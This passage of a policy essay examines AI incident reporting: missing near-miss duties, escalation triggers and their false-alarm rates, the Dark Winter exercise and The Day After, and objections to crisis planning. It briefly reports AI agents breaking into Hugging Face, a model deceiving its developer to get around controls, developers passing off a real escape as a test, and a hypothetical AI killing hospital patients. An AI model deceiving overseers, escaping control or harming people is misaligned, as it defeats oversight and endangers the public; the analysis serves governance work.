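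The law is even weaker. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined the European Union and nineteen countries that host no leading AI developer, and found no binding duty to report a near miss in any of them. Two non-binding documents come closest. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI defines near misses but lets the developer judge whether one matters enough to report. Under South Korea's guidance, financial companies should report as soon as they fear that a serious incident may occur.

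*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that a reporting system has to specify which events count, what information to give, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. Schwab and colleagues add a deadline and a consequence for failing to report. They found 27 provisions on serious incidents, 19 of which stated no consequence.

Penalties can also discourage honest reporting. India's guidelines propose a national incident database to which people could report without risking punishment. A sensible compromise would be to punish companies for hiding a near miss but not for reporting one. Some duty to report seems necessary because developers are often the only people who can see a hazard before it does harm, and they have the least incentive to disclose it.

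### How triggers work and fail

A trigger is a condition, agreed in advance, that obliges someone to respond. Without one, officials can leave reports unused, as they did near Reagan National Airport. A trigger helps with the attention step because it makes a response depend less on news coverage.

Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, compared several triggers already in use:

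| Rule | What triggers a report |
|---|---|
| International Health Regulations | A single case of certain diseases, such as smallpox or SARS |
| EU rules on computer failures in finance | Measurable thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or a disruption of more than 24 hours |
| EU AI Act | Mostly harm that has already happened, such as a death or serious damage to property |
| California's frontier AI law | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic damage, but also some cases in which a model deceives its developer |

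They then designed eight criteria of their own and applied them to ten AI incidents. The criteria cover whether AI helped cause the incident, how severe the harm was, whether it could cross borders, and whether the incident revealed a danger elsewhere. A few events, such as the theft of a model or help with making a biological weapon, call for an immediate response even if nobody has been hurt. Five of the incidents qualified for escalation, two for a lower-level alert, and three for neither.

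The exercise exposed several weaknesses in existing laws, most of which apply only after harm is confirmed. Under California's law, for example, the theft of a powerful model counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death or injury. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 killed nobody, so the law would probably have covered the attack only if they had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and had done so outside a test designed to provoke deception.

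Laws also tend to assess each incident separately. At the peak of one incident, users of the chatbot Grok created about 6,700 nonconsensual sexualised images an hour. A single image might fall below a severity threshold that the images together clearly exceed. EU financial rules deal with this by making firms combine failures that have the same cause.

Some thresholds are too vague to apply or set too high. One of the EU's triggers is the infringement of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", and a developer cannot easily tell when it has infringed them. California's thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, are clear, but they would exclude a breach that caused thousands of people serious harm of a lesser kind.

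Other harms have no starting point. OpenAI estimated that around 500,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT. Gomez and colleagues propose setting off an alarm when such a rate rises abnormally. But the alarm might never go off if the rate was already too high when measurement began.

Their criteria can fail too. The researchers discarded an alleged plot in India to use the poison ricin because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved. Asking about the cause first may exclude a real warning while investigators are still working. The sample is also small, and the same researchers wrote the criteria and judged the results.

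Any trigger sensitive enough to catch rare dangers will produce false alarms. Suppose developers report 1,000 events a year, of which five are serious, and a trigger catches four of the five but also reacts to 2 percent of the others. It will produce about 24 alarms, only four of them real. The first response should therefore be limited, such as an investigation, with restrictions only if the evidence gets stronger. Leaving everything to officials' discretion, however, can delay action. In January 2020 WHO's expert committee on COVID-19 was divided over whether to declare an emergency, and WHO declared one a week later.

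Governments could also agree now to a binding ban that takes effect only if a specified event occurs. A government that doubts the danger might accept this because it expects never to have to comply. If it puts the chance of the event at 2 percent, the expected burden is a fiftieth of that of an immediate ban. But such an agreement doesn't help against a hazard whose first visible event is the catastrophe, and a government might withdraw once the event occurred and the ban became burdensome.

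### Exercises and films

People can also experience a disaster through simulation. On June 22 and 23, 2001, mostly former senior American officials acted out National Security Council meetings during a fictional smallpox attack, in an exercise called Dark Winter. CIDRAP's *In simulated smallpox attack, vaccine shortage crippled national response* reports that the scenario began with 3,000 infections. By the end, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Dark Winter of Biological Terrorism* (2002), the disease had spread to 16,000 people in 25 states and to 15 other countries. That August, StrategyPage's *Terrorism* (2001) noted that former senator Sam Nunn had told a House hearing that the stockpile of 12 million vaccine doses lasted 12 days.

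Few people heard about the exercise at first, and most of those who did were not very alarmed, according to the University of Pittsburgh's magazine Pitt Med. Soon after the September 11 attacks, Vice President Dick Cheney watched the recordings and asked for a briefing. When a real shock frightened officials, the exercise had already given them an account of what a biological attack might do.

Dark Winter's effect on policy is hard to isolate. The government ordered 155 million doses of smallpox vaccine in November 2001, and in 2004 Congress paid for larger stockpiles of medical supplies. But officials had already ordered 40 million doses in September 2000, nine months before the exercise, and the anthrax letters gave them a stronger reason than the exercise did to buy more. These measures also funded defences rather than restricting a dangerous activity. The designers of an exercise choose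 how bad the disaster will be, and critics thought Dark Winter's scenario exaggerated how fast smallpox spreads.

About 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri, on November 20, 1983. President Ronald Reagan had seen it in October and wrote in his diary that it left him "greatly depressed". Yet two days after the broadcast, West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of new American nuclear missiles, and the Soviet delegation soon walked out of talks on limiting such weapons. Surveys generally showed that the film changed few viewers' opinions about nuclear policy.

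In 1987 the two superpowers agreed to ban this class of missile. Reagan had proposed eliminating the missiles in 1981, and Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power in 1985 explains the Soviet government's acceptance better than the film does. Admirers of the film give it some of the credit, and it may have strengthened Reagan's wish for an agreement, but there is little evidence that it changed the terms.

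### Objections to planning around a disaster

Some campaigners for AI safety think it is callous to hope for a disaster that would make their work easier. They also think this hope distracts from prevention, because anyone who expects a shock to change minds has less reason to persuade people now. Wilkinson and colleagues reply that they do not consider a crisis desirable and that preparing for one is a second-best approach. This answers the charge of callousness, since people can prepare for an event they are trying to prevent. The risk of distraction remains, because campaigners waiting for a shock might hold proposals back or avoid unpopular warnings to protect their credibility. Publishing a draft that legislators could pass at any time reduces that risk.

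An unprepared public may also fail to see an event as a warning. Suppose an AI system that controlled hospital equipment killed patients in several cities. One hospital might blame a power failure and another a faulty update, and most people might lose interest before investigators found the real cause. Japan's response to the Matsumoto attack stalled partly because the police suspected the wrong man. Beforehand, campaigners can explain the general danger and governments can agree on who will investigate. But people who expect one scenario may overlook another, and campaigners may be too quick to treat an ambiguous event as confirmation of their predictions.

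A developer might avoid setting off a trigger by splitting one failure into several small reports, describing a real escape as part of a test, or not looking for problems it would have to disclose. Rules could make this harder by counting related incidents together, accepting reports from employees and users, and letting regulators investigate incidents below the threshold. These measures would not reveal a failure that only the developer could see and chose to hide.

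Emergency powers can also outlast the emergency. After the Paris attacks of November 2015, France declared a state of emergency that lasted almost two years, and parliament then wrote versions of several of the powers into ordinary law. Wilkinson and colleagues want courts to limit emergency powers over AI and governments to disclose how they use them. If legislators write these powers before a crisis, opponents have time to object, and legislators can specify what triggers the powers and what ends them, such as a sunset clause.

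People can also prepare bad proposals in advance, and a frightened legislature may pass them as quickly as Congress passed the Patriot Act. Public debate on a draft before a crisis gives legislators a better chance to reject its worst provisions.
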